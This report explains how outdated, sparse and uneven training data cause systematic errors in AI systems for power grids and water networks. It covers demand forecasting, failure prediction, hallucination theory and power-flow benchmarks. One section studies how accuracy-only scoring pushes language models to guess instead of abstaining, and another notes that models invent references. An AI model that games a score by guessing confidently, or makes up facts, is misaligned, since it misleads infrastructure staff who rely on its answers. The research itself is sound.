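# Knowledge Limits and Training-Data Gaps as Sources of Error in AI Systems for Critical Infrastructure

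## What AI systems do in infrastructure and where their knowledge comes from

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger public safety or essential services, such as electricity, water, transport and telecommunications. The operators of these systems use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, predict which pipes or transformers will fail, propose how a grid should run and answer engineers' questions. The software often comes from an outside vendor. Nearly all of it uses machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from recorded examples, called training data, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The quality of the training data therefore limits the quality of the output. The data may be out of date, hold few examples of rare events, or cover some places and equipment better than others, and the resulting errors tend to repeat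 instead of cancelling out.

Infrastructure providers have used AI tools for prediction and anomaly detection for many years, according to a workshop report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Their use of generative AI, which produces text, code or other content, is more recent.

### From the record to the control room

Every day, a grid operator must decide which power stations should be ready to run the next day. That decision depends on how much electricity people will use in each hour (Farland, 2013, *Zonal and Regional Load Forecasting in the New England Wholesale Electricity Market*). ISO New England, which operates the New England grid, sets out how its staff forecast this demand in *Create Demand Forecast*, a procedure it adopted in December 2023. A forecaster publishes hourly figures for the current day and the next six days by 5.30 a.m., and a second version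 by 9.30 a.m.

The forecaster starts with records of past demand and weather, then adds weather forecasts from several vendors and separate forecasts of rooftop solar output, after checking how accurate each vendor has been over the last seven days. A set of artificial neural networks then predicts hourly demand from inputs that include the current day's demand and a temperature index. A neural network is a program made of many simple calculating units, and training adjusts the strength of the links between them until the outputs come close to the recorded outcomes. Some of the networks give much more weight to the last two days, while others weight the recent past evenly. Another program searches the archive for up to five days that resemble the forecast day in weekday, temperature and other respects, and the forecaster adjusts their recorded demand for growth and differences in weather.

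The forecaster compares the results, weights each model and makes manual changes where they seem necessary. A colleague reviews the work. The finished forecast goes to a public website and to the energy management system, the software control-room staff use to run the grid, and is the basis for planning the grid's operation. If actual demand differs from the forecast by more than 400 megawatts (MW) and the gap looks likely to last, the forecaster updates the data and runs the models again.

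People intervene at almost every step, but most of the information they weigh also comes from past data: the relationships the networks have learned, the archive of similar days, and the seven-day accuracy scores. This works well on ordinary days. *AI in Grid Operations and Planning* (Zheng, 2025) reports that ISO New England has used neural networks for this purpose for over 20 years and aims for an average error of 1.8% from October to May and 2.6% in summer. These are targets, not results, but an operator would be unlikely to set them if its forecasts usually missed by far more.

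### Predictive models and language models

The demand forecast comes from a predictive model, the first of two kinds of AI system. Predictive models are trained mainly on measurements. They take in data such as temperature, voltage or the age of a transformer, and return a number, such as tomorrow's peak demand, or a category, such as "likely to fail". Six grid operators from Australia, Europe and the United States compared their uses of AI in September 2024, and according to AEMO, the Australian participant, most were exploring machine learning for operational forecasting. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper by the operator that manages about 90% of the Texas electric load, describes two tools already in use. One forecasts how much charge the grid's batteries hold, and the other the demand of large customers that can vary their consumption. Both average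 the results of several models, and ERCOT runs an additional neural network for some extreme weather conditions.

Failure prediction works in a similar way. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) describes how the utility Entergy Louisiana analyses smart-meter data to find distribution transformers that are close to failing, so crews can replace them first. The system has reportedly prevented 536 outages, though any such count depends on estimating which transformers would have failed if left alone.

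The other family is large language models (LLMs), which learn mostly from very large text collections and produce text in reply to a question or instruction. Developers usually build some randomness into them, so the same question can produce different answers. California's grid operator is piloting an assistant that picks out the relevant details in written outage reports and connects them with grid and weather data. Southern California Edison, a utility, has given the engineers in its network operations centre a chatbot that draws on the company's telecommunications manuals. According to Stewart and colleagues, the output in both cases goes to staff, who decide what to do.

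Where each family is used follows a rough pattern. In joint guidance from December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, and their partners sort examples of AI use by the Purdue model, a common way to divide an industrial network into levels. The lower levels hold operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment, while the upper levels hold ordinary business systems.

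| Purdue level | What sits there | Examples of AI use | Usual family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, actuators and other field devices | Source of measurements for training | Predictive |
| 1 | Local controllers of a process or line | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies or balance load | Predictive |
| 2 | Supervisory control systems and operators' screens | Early signs of trouble in equipment | Predictive |
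| 3 | Site-wide supervision and archives of measurements | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to staff | Predictive |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Workflow, analysis of data exported from below | Language models and AI agents, alongside other tools |

The pattern may not hold, since ERCOT expects that LLMs could one day interpret the state of the grid in an emergency and recommend actions such as load shedding, which means deliberately disconnecting some customers to save the rest of the system. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. The two positions are compatible on paper, because recommending an action is different from deciding to take it. But an operator with minutes to act in an emergency has little time to check a recommendation before following it.

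### Stale data, sparse data and uneven documentation

Stale data were accurate when recorded but no longer describe the system. New England's demand record went stale because of rooftop solar. Panels behind a customer's meter supply part of that customer's demand directly, and the grid operator sees only the remainder. *Expanded Weather Analytics for 21-Day to Intra-Day Load Forecasting* (Knowland, 2023), a presentation by ISO New England's forecasting manager, reports that the capacity of these panels grew from almost nothing before 2013 to nearly 6,000 MW in 2023, and that the operator could not see their output in real time. When staff added the estimated solar output back into the 2023 figures, the daily curve had much the same shape as in 2013. The daily pattern of consumption had changed little, but midday demand on the grid had dropped.

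Forecasts lost more accuracy for the middle of the day than for the night. Old records account for only part of that loss, because clouds now raise and lower demand and are far harder to forecast than temperature. ISO New England added solar output to its forecasting process in 2019. For some models, staff also add past solar output back into the demand record, retrain the model on this reconstituted demand, and subtract the solar forecast from its prediction.

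Sparse data contain too few examples of a condition for a model to learn it. This problem arises in the search for similar days. If no past day meets the criteria, ISO New England tells the forecaster to widen them until the program finds at least one. A very unusual day therefore gets a worse match, and the forecaster has to make up the difference with adjustments. Data centres pose the same problem in forecasts years ahead. ISO New England's *ISO-NE establishes forecast framework for data centers, other ‘large loads’* (2026) introduces the operator's first forecast of very large new customers, in a region that has not yet had the growth seen elsewhere. The region's history therefore offers little to learn from. The usual explanatory variables may not help much either, since, as Stewart and colleagues observe, a data centre's consumption follows its computing work and not the weather or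 the time of day.

Documentation is uneven when records are more complete or accurate for some places, assets or periods than for others. Until July 2023, the New England forecast used weather data from eight cities. The operator then raised the number to 23, and Knowland notes that every load zone, the unit for which the operator makes its regional forecasts, is now represented. A forecast for a zone without its own weather station has to use temperatures from somewhere else, and if that place is usually milder, the forecast will usually be off in the same direction.

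### Terms for the resulting errors

That last case is a systematic error: it recurs in the same direction or the same group of cases, so averaging does not remove it. A model trained only on New England demand from before the solar boom would keep overestimating midday demand on sunny days, and its average forecast for a month of such days would also be too high.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in the training data and the conditions in which a system is used. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the research, distinguishes two forms. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome stays the same, as when a summer is hotter than any on record but people respond to heat as before. In the other form, the relation itself changes, which is usually called concept drift when it happens over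 time. Rooftop solar has caused such a change, because the same hour, month and temperature now go with less demand on the grid than they once did. The survey itself uses electricity demand as an example and reports, as a common observation, that demand models fail when the climate changes or renewable energy spreads.

A single case unlike those in the training data is out-of-distribution. An ordinary forecasting model can still return a figure for such a case, and the figure looks like any other. Operators can attach a range to the forecast, but that range may also depend on past data. A prototype that ISO New England (2026) presented in March derives its ranges partly from the forecast errors of earlier years. Such ranges are a fair guide as long as future errors resemble past ones, which a distribution shift puts in doubt.

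For language models, the corresponding term is the knowledge cutoff, the date after which the training data contain little or nothing. For example, the 24th revision of the forecasting procedure described above took effect in December 2023 and deleted, among other things, a reference to eight cities from the step on weather forecasts. An LLM whose training text ended in the summer of 2023 could have been trained only on the earlier wording, and it could not answer from the new version unless someone supplied it.

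### Training data and reference data

Supplying the new version means giving the system reference data, which are records it looks up while running, such as maps, asset registers, network diagrams and manuals. Zheng describes a pilot chatbot at ISO New England that works this way. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search retrieves passages from the organisation's own documents and an LLM composes an answer from them. Zheng reports that the chatbot works very well in testing but gives no figures.

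Errors can come from either kind of data, and they need different fixes. When an LLM reproduces a network's layout incorrectly from its training, adding verified network information to the prompt can help, as *PS-HalluBench* (Chowdhury, Rahman and Li, 2026) found in tests on power-system questions. If the diagram in the archive is itself out of date, even a better model will reproduce its errors, so the archive has to be corrected.

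Errors can enter predictive models in the same two ways, through the data they look up and the data they were trained on. If a water utility's asset register gives the wrong installation year for a main, even a sound failure model will rank that main wrongly until someone corrects the entry. If the register is correct but the training data include only a handful of bursts in that type of pipe, the utility needs more examples. Errors in the data that a program looks up can also be hard to spot from its output. ERCOT found that most anomalies in its market prices came from wrong input data in the program that dispatches power stations (a conventional optimiser, not a learned model), and that some issues could go undetected for over six months.

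### Why infrastructure records have gaps

Water mains and substations can outlive several generations of record-keeping, and records can be lost or garbled each time they move from paper to a database or from one database to a newer one. Older equipment often lacks standard data formats, according to CISA and ASD's ACSC, and proprietary systems and the large number of suppliers make records harder to combine. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, collects large amounts of data but admits that much of it is incomplete or inconsistent, scattered across separate systems and hard to access, and it says that fixing this should be its top priority. Stewart and colleagues describe power-system data in general as fragmented across control systems, grid sensors, smart meters and asset databases that take readings at different intervals.

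Serious failures are also rare, so training data contains few examples of them. ISO New England has a tool that estimates the probability that a transmission line will fail in forecast weather. It matters most in hurricanes and severe winter storms, the conditions with the fewest past examples. Maintenance further reduces the number of recorded failures, because when a crew replaces a worn transformer in time, nobody learns when it would have failed. The cybersecurity agencies likewise list the difficulty of capturing safety-related edge cases among the obstacles to good data, and they look to operators' expertise to fill the gap.

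Operators cannot easily fill gaps in their data with examples from elsewhere, for two reasons. Much equipment is bespoke, so one plant's history may be a poor guide to another's. Operators also have good reason to keep their data private, because network diagrams and asset inventories remain valuable to attackers for years. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore advise operators not to share sensitive data with AI models, especially externally hosted ones, and to limit what vendors may train on. The agencies also call for comprehensive, high-quality datasets. An operator with a long history of its own may be able to meet both demands, but small operators will find it harder. CSET lists training data among the things that less well-resourced providers need help to obtain. The secrecy also affects general-purpose LLMs, and ERCOT lists limited domain-specific training data among their weaknesses.

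### What different kinds of evidence can establish

How much harm such gaps do is an empirical question, and no one kind of evidence can replace the others. Theory can show that a gap must produce a certain error if its assumptions hold, but not how often they hold on a real network. An experiment can remove one kind of data, keep everything else fixed and measure the damage, though usually on a simulated system or a set of test questions. Observation of systems in use gives the size of the errors that operators actually meet but does not separate their causes. In New England's midday forecasts, for example, the effects of clouds and old records are mixed together. Incident investigations can reconstruct a single failure in great detail, but they leave out the days when the same gap did no harm. Surveys of practitioners record the problems that engineers have noticed, so they may miss a small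 error that repeats in one district for years.

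## How a gap in the data becomes a systematic error

Developers test a model on past cases before it goes into use and report its average error. The average error in use is often higher. A short calculation shows where the difference comes from once the cases are divided into groups, such as mild and very cold days, or cast-iron and plastic water mains.

### A changed mix and a changed world

For each group g, let p_g be its share of the training data and R_g the model's error rate on that group when tested. In use, the group has the share q_g and the error rate R′_g. If the test cases come from the same records as the training data, as they usually do, the tested average is Σ p_g R_g, where Σ means the sum over all groups. The average in use is Σ q_g R′_g. Subtracting one from the other, and adding and subtracting Σ q_g R_g along the way, gives:

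change in error = Σ (q_g − p_g) R_g + Σ q_g (R′_g − R_g)

The sum on the left is the mix term. It is positive when groups that the model handles badly turn up more often than they did in the training data, even if the model does no worse on any single group. The sum on the right is the change term, which is positive when the same kind of case now produces a larger error because the world has changed. Suppose a demand model has these figures:

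| Group | Share in training data | Share in use | Error when tested | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days | 95% | 80% | 2% | 2% |
| Very cold days | 5% | 20% | 6% | 10% |

The average error rises by 1.4 percentage points, from 2.2% to 3.6%. The mix term accounts for 0.6 points of the rise and the change term for 0.8. More examples of very cold days from the old records would help with the mix, but the model needs new records to learn how people now behave in the cold. The split depends on how finely the days are grouped. If "very cold" days become colder still, the change term will include the effect of the weather, as though behaviour had changed.

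*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) uses the same two-part formula to diagnose models whose performance has dropped. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) considers a model trained on data from one American state, such as West Virginia, and used in others, such as Maryland. It separates the two effects by comparing the old and new error rates on a common distribution of cases.

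If a group never appeared in the tests, its p_g is zero and its R_g is unmeasured. The q_g R_g terms in the formula cancel, leaving q_g R′_g as the group's contribution to the error in use. The size of that contribution can't be estimated from the test results. If the group makes up 2% of cases and the error rate is the share of wrong answers, it can add between zero and two percentage points. If the error is that of a forecast in megawatts, the contribution has no such upper limit.

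The formula also works if R_g is the average signed error, which shows whether the model's predictions are too high or too low. This version is more useful for stale data.

### Stale data: a model that missed the switch to electric heating

Suppose a model has learned that demand rises by 20 MW for every degree the temperature falls below a reference point. Households then switch to electric heating, and the true figure becomes 30 MW. On every day that is 15 degrees below the reference, the model adds 300 MW when it should add 450 MW, so its forecast is 150 MW too low. If each forecast also has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 200 MW, averaging the errors over 100 of these days shrinks the random part to about 20 MW but leaves the 150 MW shortfall unchanged.

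On a day only three degrees below the reference, the shortfall is 30 MW, which is hard to distinguish from random error. A mild winter can therefore pass without anyone noticing that the model is out of date. Even the 150 MW shortfall would be well below the 400 MW gap at which ISO New England's forecasters rerun their models.

Retraining has a limited effect if the old records stay in the training data. With eight winters of the old behaviour and two of the new, all with similar weather and equal weight, the best-fitting figure is 22 MW per degree, and the forecast for the cold day is still 120 MW too low. Dropping the old winters would remove the error, but the model would then have only two winters of very cold days to learn from.

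### Sparse data: the 100-year event

A 100-year event has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. If the years are independent and the odds stay constant, a 40-year record has a 67% chance (0.99 to the power 40) of containing no such event, a 27% chance of containing exactly one, and a 6% chance of containing two or more. There is a 33% chance of at least one event in the next 40 years, which is a normal working life for much infrastructure.

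An operator whose 40-year record contains no example of the event can neither train a model on it nor test how the model handles it, because the test cases come from the same record. A simple count would put the risk at zero. If the record contains exactly one example, the count suggests one event every 40 years, which is two and a half times the true rate. A single storm or flood also doesn't provide enough data for the model to separate typical features from accidental ones.

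Waiting for more data is not practical, because a record would have to cover about 300 years to have a 95% chance of including at least one event. Operators could instead pool their records. Ten independent 40-year records would together have about a 98% chance of including at least one event. But neighbouring utilities experience the same storms, so ten of their records contain much less information than ten independent ones.

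### Uneven documentation: errors in a tenth of the network

Suppose a utility has good records for 90% of its network and poor ones for the rest. Its model is wrong in 5% of cases on the well-documented part and 40% on the rest. The overall error rate is 8.5%, which may look acceptable even though the poorly documented tenth of the network accounts for 4 of those 8.5 percentage points, or 47% of the errors.

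If the utility tests the model only where it has good records, it will report an error rate of 5%. Improving the model can also hide the problem. If better software halves the error rate in the well-documented part but doesn't help the people living in the poorly documented tenth, the overall rate falls to 6.25%, and that tenth then accounts for 64% of the errors.

An overall average cannot reveal this pattern, so someone has to look for it group by group. The method in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* searches for subgroups in which performance has dropped sharply between two settings. A domain expert must first set the smallest subgroup and the smallest drop worth reporting. If the minimum size is 15% of cases, the search could miss a subgroup that makes up 10% of cases, even if the model performs badly on it.

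### Records that go missing because of the outcome

In these examples, records are missing because of age, chance or poor administration. The problem is harder when records are missing because of the outcome the model should predict. If a fire destroys a random tenth of a utility's pipe histories, estimates of the burst rate become less certain but not biased. The estimates will be too low, however, if most of the missing histories belong to pipes that burst.

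Tamang and colleagues call the general problem sample selection bias and give the example of a handwriting dataset. Whoever compiles it may throw out illegible characters, even though people write some characters unclearly more often than others. The remaining examples are then neater than the handwriting the model will process in use.

A pipe register can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that 40 of a utility's 100 old mains lie in corrosive soil and have a 10% chance of bursting each year, while the other 60 have a 1% chance, for an average of 4.6%. The utility replaces the 40 bad mains and deletes their entries from the register. The old mains still listed have only a 1% chance of bursting each year, so a model trained on the register will treat old mains as safe and underestimate the danger to those in corrosive soil in the next district. Electricity meters can produce a similar gap,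 since a meter without backup power records nothing during an outage.

Testing on more cases from the same register will not expose the error, because those cases have the same gap. The error rate measured in testing, R_g, is therefore too low. Collecting more data in the same way makes the estimate more precise but no more accurate. To expose the error, the utility would have to restore the deleted entries or find another source, such as old repair invoices.

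### Inspections that follow the model's predictions

A model can also help create the gap in its own data. Suppose a utility with two districts inspects 100 km of pipe a year and finds a defect in 5% of the kilometres it inspects in either district. By chance, the record starts with six defects in district A and four in district B. If the utility divides its inspections in proportion to recorded defects, it will find about three defects a year in A and two in B. After four years, the record will contain about 18 defects in A and 12 in B. A still appears to have 60% of the defects, and the larger numbers make this look better established.

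If all the inspections go to the highest-ranked district, the distortion grows. After four years, the record shows 26 defects in A and four in B, so A appears to have 87% of the network's defects even though the two districts are equally bad.

When inspections are proportional, dividing defects by kilometres inspected solves the problem, because it gives both districts a rate of 5%. When every inspection goes to A, the utility has no recent findings from which to calculate a rate for B. It can avoid this by inspecting some randomly chosen places, although this means spending money on pipes that the model rates as sound.

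Two things weaken the loop. First, a burst that floods a street enters the record wherever it happens, so the loop affects a model trained on bursts less than one trained on inspection findings. Second, as crews fix the pipes in A, inspectors will find fewer defects there, and a model that gives more weight to recent findings may eventually send inspectors to B.

### Rare facts in language models

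LLMs also have sparse data, in that their training documents mention some facts only rarely. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2022) reports that models answered a question more accurately when more training documents mentioned the people, places or things in the question and its answer. This relationship held across several question sets, training collections and model sizes, and the evidence was causal as well as correlational. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the paper estimates that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to compete on questions with little support in the training data. Letting a model look up documents reduced its dependence on how often its training data covered a fact.

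The models of 2022 are long out of date, but later work has found similar results. *CoLoTa* (2025) cites two studies in which LLMs were worse at memorising rarely mentioned facts, and another in which models with advanced coding skills did much worse on infrequent categories than on frequent ones.

### A floor under a base model's error rate

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical reason why rare facts lead to hallucinations, which it defines as plausible falsehoods. The result applies to base models, which are LLMs that have learned to predict text but have not yet had the later training that shapes their answers.

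A base model assigns a probability to every possible statement, so the proof uses it as a classifier that accepts statements above a certain probability as valid and rejects the rest. Kalai and colleagues consider testing this classifier on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. They prove that the model's rate of producing errors must be at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus some corrections. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern. If the birthday was not in the training data, the classifier has no basis for distinguishing the right date from the wrong ones, so the model will produce wrong dates.

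How many facts are missing from the training data? A method that goes back to Alan Turing gives an estimate: the share of a sample that consists of items seen exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. If a birdwatcher has seen many species only once, there are probably many more still to see. Putting the two steps together, Kalai and colleagues show that, with at least 99% probability:

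error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the number of facts seen exactly once divided by N, the number of training examples, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, which is 364 for birthdays. δ measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities are from the frequencies in the training data. A calibrated language model is similar to a weather forecaster whose predictions of a 30% chance of rain are followed by rain about 30% of the time. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

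The correction terms substantially reduce the guaranteed minimum error rate when the dataset is small. For birthdays with s at 20% and δ at zero, the minimum is about 18% with 100 million training examples, but only about 8% with one million. With 10,000, the correction exceeds s and the theorem guarantees no minimum. The theorem therefore guarantees little or nothing about errors on a small specialist collection of facts, although a model may still get many of them wrong.

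*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, the peer-reviewed version) contrasts birthdays with the capitals of countries. Capitals appear many times in the training text, and models rarely get them wrong. Other facts, such as dates in obituaries and details in the notes of town meetings, may appear only once. Many facts about infrastructure, such as the setting of one protective relay recorded in a single commissioning report, are probably like this.

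The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The training data contain no errors.
- Each question has one correct answer, unrelated to the answers to other questions, and every possible answer was equally likely to be the correct one.
- There is only one way to write each fact.
- The questions in use come from the same distribution as those in training.

Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the training data contain mistakes, when a fact can take several forms, or when the questions differ from those in training. The requirement that answers follow no pattern is more restrictive, because the theorem covers only facts that meet it. The minimum error rate also falls if the model is poorly calibrated. Standard training on text usually produces good calibration, but later training can undo it, as it did for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions.

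### What happens when a model can decline to answer

Under the theorem, "I don't know" is a valid response, so a model can avoid the floor by abstaining when it lacks the information. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates because it answers only from a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer.

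Developers have had little incentive to build models that abstain. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or for abstaining, so guessing can only raise a model's score. On one set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Letting a model search documents does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess can still raise its score when the search finds nothing useful.

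Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a correct one earns one, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. The right penalty depends on the use, and they note that a made-up capacity limit for a lift is worse than a made-up acronym. They tested four leading models from 2025 with and without a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy under ordinary scoring but raised every model's score when the question stated the penalty. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was three or nine points, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

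### Objections to the argument

An earlier version of the theorem, by Kalai and Vempala (2023) in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, applied to calibrated models that generate statements without being given a question. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that its guarantee weakens as the training data grow, unless one adds a further assumption. That left open the possibility that enough data would solve the problem. They prove that it would not, because under the remaining assumptions any model that produces statements outside its training data will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. Giving up calibration therefore helps only if the model stops making new claims.

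The theorem covers sparse data but not outdated data, a limitation that matters more for infrastructure. The 2023 framework defines a fact as any statement that can occur in the source of the training text, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only if it produces something that is not in Wikipedia. By that definition, a model that accurately repeats a switching procedure withdrawn five years ago has made no error. The 2025 version assumes that everything in the training data is valid, which excludes withdrawn procedures. Kalai and colleagues list false training text and distribution shift as separate causes of error.

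Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, object that the 2023 framework treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. In science, as in engineering, some untested ideas are much more plausible than others. An LLM that knows a transformer's rating and voltage can calculate its full-load current without ever having seen the figure. A water main of unrecorded material is more likely to be made of whatever the utility was laying at the time. For facts like these, the floor may be much too high. Even so, Uzunoglu and colleagues show that a model drawing on candidates with a 50% chance of being true will produce, on average, one falsehood for every discovery. If 80% of the mains from a certain decade are cast iron, a model that always answers "cast iron" will be wrong about a fifth of them, and its errors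 will include every main made of something else.

LLMs also make errors about things that are mentioned often. They are notorious for inventing references, even though books and articles tend to appear in many places, such as authors' web pages and other people's reference lists. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that rarity does not explain this and suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

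Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the predicted relationship. They trained very simple language models on 10,000 facts about films and varied the share that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem allows a hallucination rate below the share of one-off facts because calibration also worsened as the share rose. They also trained four small neural language models on invented biographies, and fewer one-off facts again led to fewer hallucinations. In one model, repeating a random 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training worsened calibration but cut hallucinations by roughly 40%. In two of the others, the same repetition at that stage increased hallucinations.

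These experiments support the direction of the effect, but the exact relationship varied so much between models and datasets that Miao and Kearns did not attempt a general formula. The models were also tiny by current standards. The review was not wholly independent, since the paper lists its reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, which match the initials and affiliations of Kalai and Vempala.

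### The size of the errors

The figures for heating, pipes and inspections are invented, so they don't show how large the errors are in practice. The formulas apply equally well to figures that produce harmless errors. If electric heating had added 1 MW per degree instead of 10, the cold-day forecast would be only 15 MW too low, which few operators would worry about.

In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala describes the work on language models as "entirely theoretical". The floor applies to base models, but operators generally use models that have had further training and can often search documents. Even for a base model, an operator would need to know how often each relevant fact appears in the training text to calculate the floor. Ordinary test scores are a poor substitute because, as *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026)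 argues, common evaluation methods obscure how models perform on rare knowledge.

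## Experiments on grid, weather and flood models

In most experiments on data gaps, researchers train a model on one set of conditions, then test it both on new cases from those conditions and on cases that the training data lacked. The difference between the two scores shows how much the gap reduces performance. Some researchers change only the test conditions, for instance by raising demand on a simulated grid. Others withhold one kind of case from training, such as the strongest storms, and test the model on those cases. Withholding cases can isolate the effect of the gap. Changing the test conditions is easier, but it usually alters several things at once, which makes the result harder to interpret.

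### Optimal power flow

Grid operators repeatedly solve a problem called optimal power flow. They must find how much each power station should produce to meet the demand at every point of the grid at the lowest total cost. The plan must not overload a line, exceed a station's capacity or push voltages outside their permitted range. The full version, AC optimal power flow, uses the equations of alternating current, which are nonlinear and slow to solve for a large grid. Operators often use a linear approximation called DC optimal power flow, which is quicker but can produce plans that would violate the real grid's limits. A neural network can avoid the slow calculation by learning from thousands of solved examples to predict station outputs directly from demand.

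Liu, He and colleagues (2026) compared 12 learning methods for the AC problem and 11 for the DC problem in *ML-OPF-Bench*, using standard test networks with 30, 118 and 300 buses (the points where lines, power stations and customers connect). They varied the loads at random around their normal levels, solved each case with a conventional program and kept only the cases that had a workable solution. Each model learned from 10,000 cases per network. Some methods only imitate the solved examples, while others add a penalty during training for plans that break the network's limits. A few hybrid methods combine the model's output with conventional optimisation.

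Liu and colleagues ranked the methods by accuracy, cost, violations of the limits and speed. A plain neural network came first on the AC problem. They then changed the conditions on the 118-bus network without retraining the models. In the table, error is the average difference between the predicted and best station outputs, as a percentage of the average output. Overload is the average amount by which the worst-loaded line exceeded its rating in the heavy-load test.

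| Method | Problem | Error, familiar conditions | Error, more variable loads | Error, heavy and congested | Overload, heavy and congested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | AC | 0.306% | 1.549% | 87.063% | 124% |
| Linear regression | AC | 0.518% | 1.917% | 100.550% | 338% |
| Neural network with penalties | AC | 1.088% | 1.919% | 69.080% | 257% |
| Neural network with penalties, then solver | AC | 0.000% | 0.000% | 0.000% | 0% |
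| Neural network | DC | 0.711% | 1.455% | 78.020% | 146% |
| Neural network with penalties, then projection | DC | 0.421% | 0.962% | 13.174% | 0% |

Doubling the variability of the loads raised the top-ranked AC method's error about fivefold, but the error stayed small. Heavy, congested conditions raised it by a factor of about 285, and the worst-loaded line carried on average more than twice its rating. The plans also looked about 26% cheaper than the best workable plan, because a plan that breaks the limits can cost less than any plan that respects them, and an operator who tracked only cost would take this for a real saving.

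Training penalties did not prevent the failure. They trained the models to stay within the limits of the training scenario, but the heavy-load test used different limits. Most of the models take only the loads as input, so they received no information about the change. New limits can also change the best plan for a load that was in the training data. The 87% error therefore reflects both unfamiliar loads and outdated limits, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. Liu and colleagues ran the shift tests only on the 118-bus network, so the size of the effect on other networks is unknown.

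### Enforcing the limits after the prediction

Only two methods kept violations low under heavy load, and both correct the model's output with conventional optimisation. In the DC problem, projection replaces the predicted plan with the closest plan that satisfies every limit. The corrected plans obeyed the new limits but differed from the best plans by 13% and cost 3.8% more.

In the AC problem, a program checks the predicted plan and passes the case to an ordinary solver if the plan breaks any limit. Every test case failed this check, even in familiar conditions, so the near-perfect scores belong to the solver. The correction also uses up most of the time the neural network was supposed to save. On the 118-bus network under heavy load, a case took about 600 milliseconds with the solver, against 13 milliseconds for the neural network alone. On the 300-bus network, a case with the solver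 took about 1.6 seconds in familiar conditions, and the solver failed in 108 of 1,000 cases.

Both corrections used the new limits, while the neural network was trained only under the old ones. In a control room, the limits would come from reference data, and the optimiser would enforce a line rating just as strictly if it were wrong.

### More data and limit violations

Liu and colleagues also varied the number of training examples on the 118-bus network from 1,000 to 35,000. With 1,000 examples, linear regression had the lowest prediction error on both problems. On the DC problem its error was 1.0%, compared with 1.8% for the plain neural network. With 35,000 examples, the neural network's error fell to 0.3%, while linear regression barely improved. An operator with little historical data may therefore predict more accurately with a simple model.

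More training data reduced violations less reliably than it reduced prediction error. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 35,000 examples, the DC neural network's error fell by about four-fifths, but its average violation of the power stations' limits rose from 0.001 to 0.013 in the benchmark's units. On the AC problem, progress was slowest in reactive power, the part of the power that flows back and forth without doing useful work but helps maintain voltage. The fitted trends imply that ten times as much data would cut the neural network's prediction error by about 72% and its reactive-power violations by about 30%, although the second trend fits the results only loosely.

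The benchmark did not test why a more accurate model can break more limits, but the training method suggests a reason. It rewards predictions for being close to the cheapest plan, whether they fall above or below it, and that plan often runs a power station at its limit. If the best output for a station is its maximum of 100 MW, a prediction of 101 MW is more accurate than one of 95 MW but breaks the limit. The plain neural network also does not predict reactive power. A separate calculation derives it from the predicted voltages and station outputs, so the training does not correct reactive-power errors directly.

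All the additional examples also came from familiar conditions, so no matter how many an operator collects, none will include a congested grid.

### Fault detection under shifted conditions

Grid protection systems have to recognise faults, such as short circuits, and quickly disconnect the affected equipment, but they should ignore harmless events, such as routine switching. In *EvEMTBench*, Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026) tested models on 50-millisecond stretches of simulated voltage and current measurements from four grids, with voltages from 20 to 345 kilovolts. The main tasks included detecting a fault, identifying its type and estimating its position along the line.

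Oelhaf and colleagues trained each model on cases with varied operating conditions and faults. They tested it on unseen cases of the same kind and on a shifted set, in which the grid stays in one operating state and the fault properties change in planned steps.

Some scores improved under the shift. On a simple grid with a double line measured at both ends, the average error in locating a fault fell from 16.1% of the line's length to 5.2%. Oelhaf and colleagues do not interpret this as robustness, because the shifted set contained a single operating state and faults at only five positions. Such a change in the mix of cases can itself raise or lower the average error. On the medium-voltage grid, with measurements from only one end, the error rose from 23.9% to 30.5%, which is close to the error from always guessing the average position.

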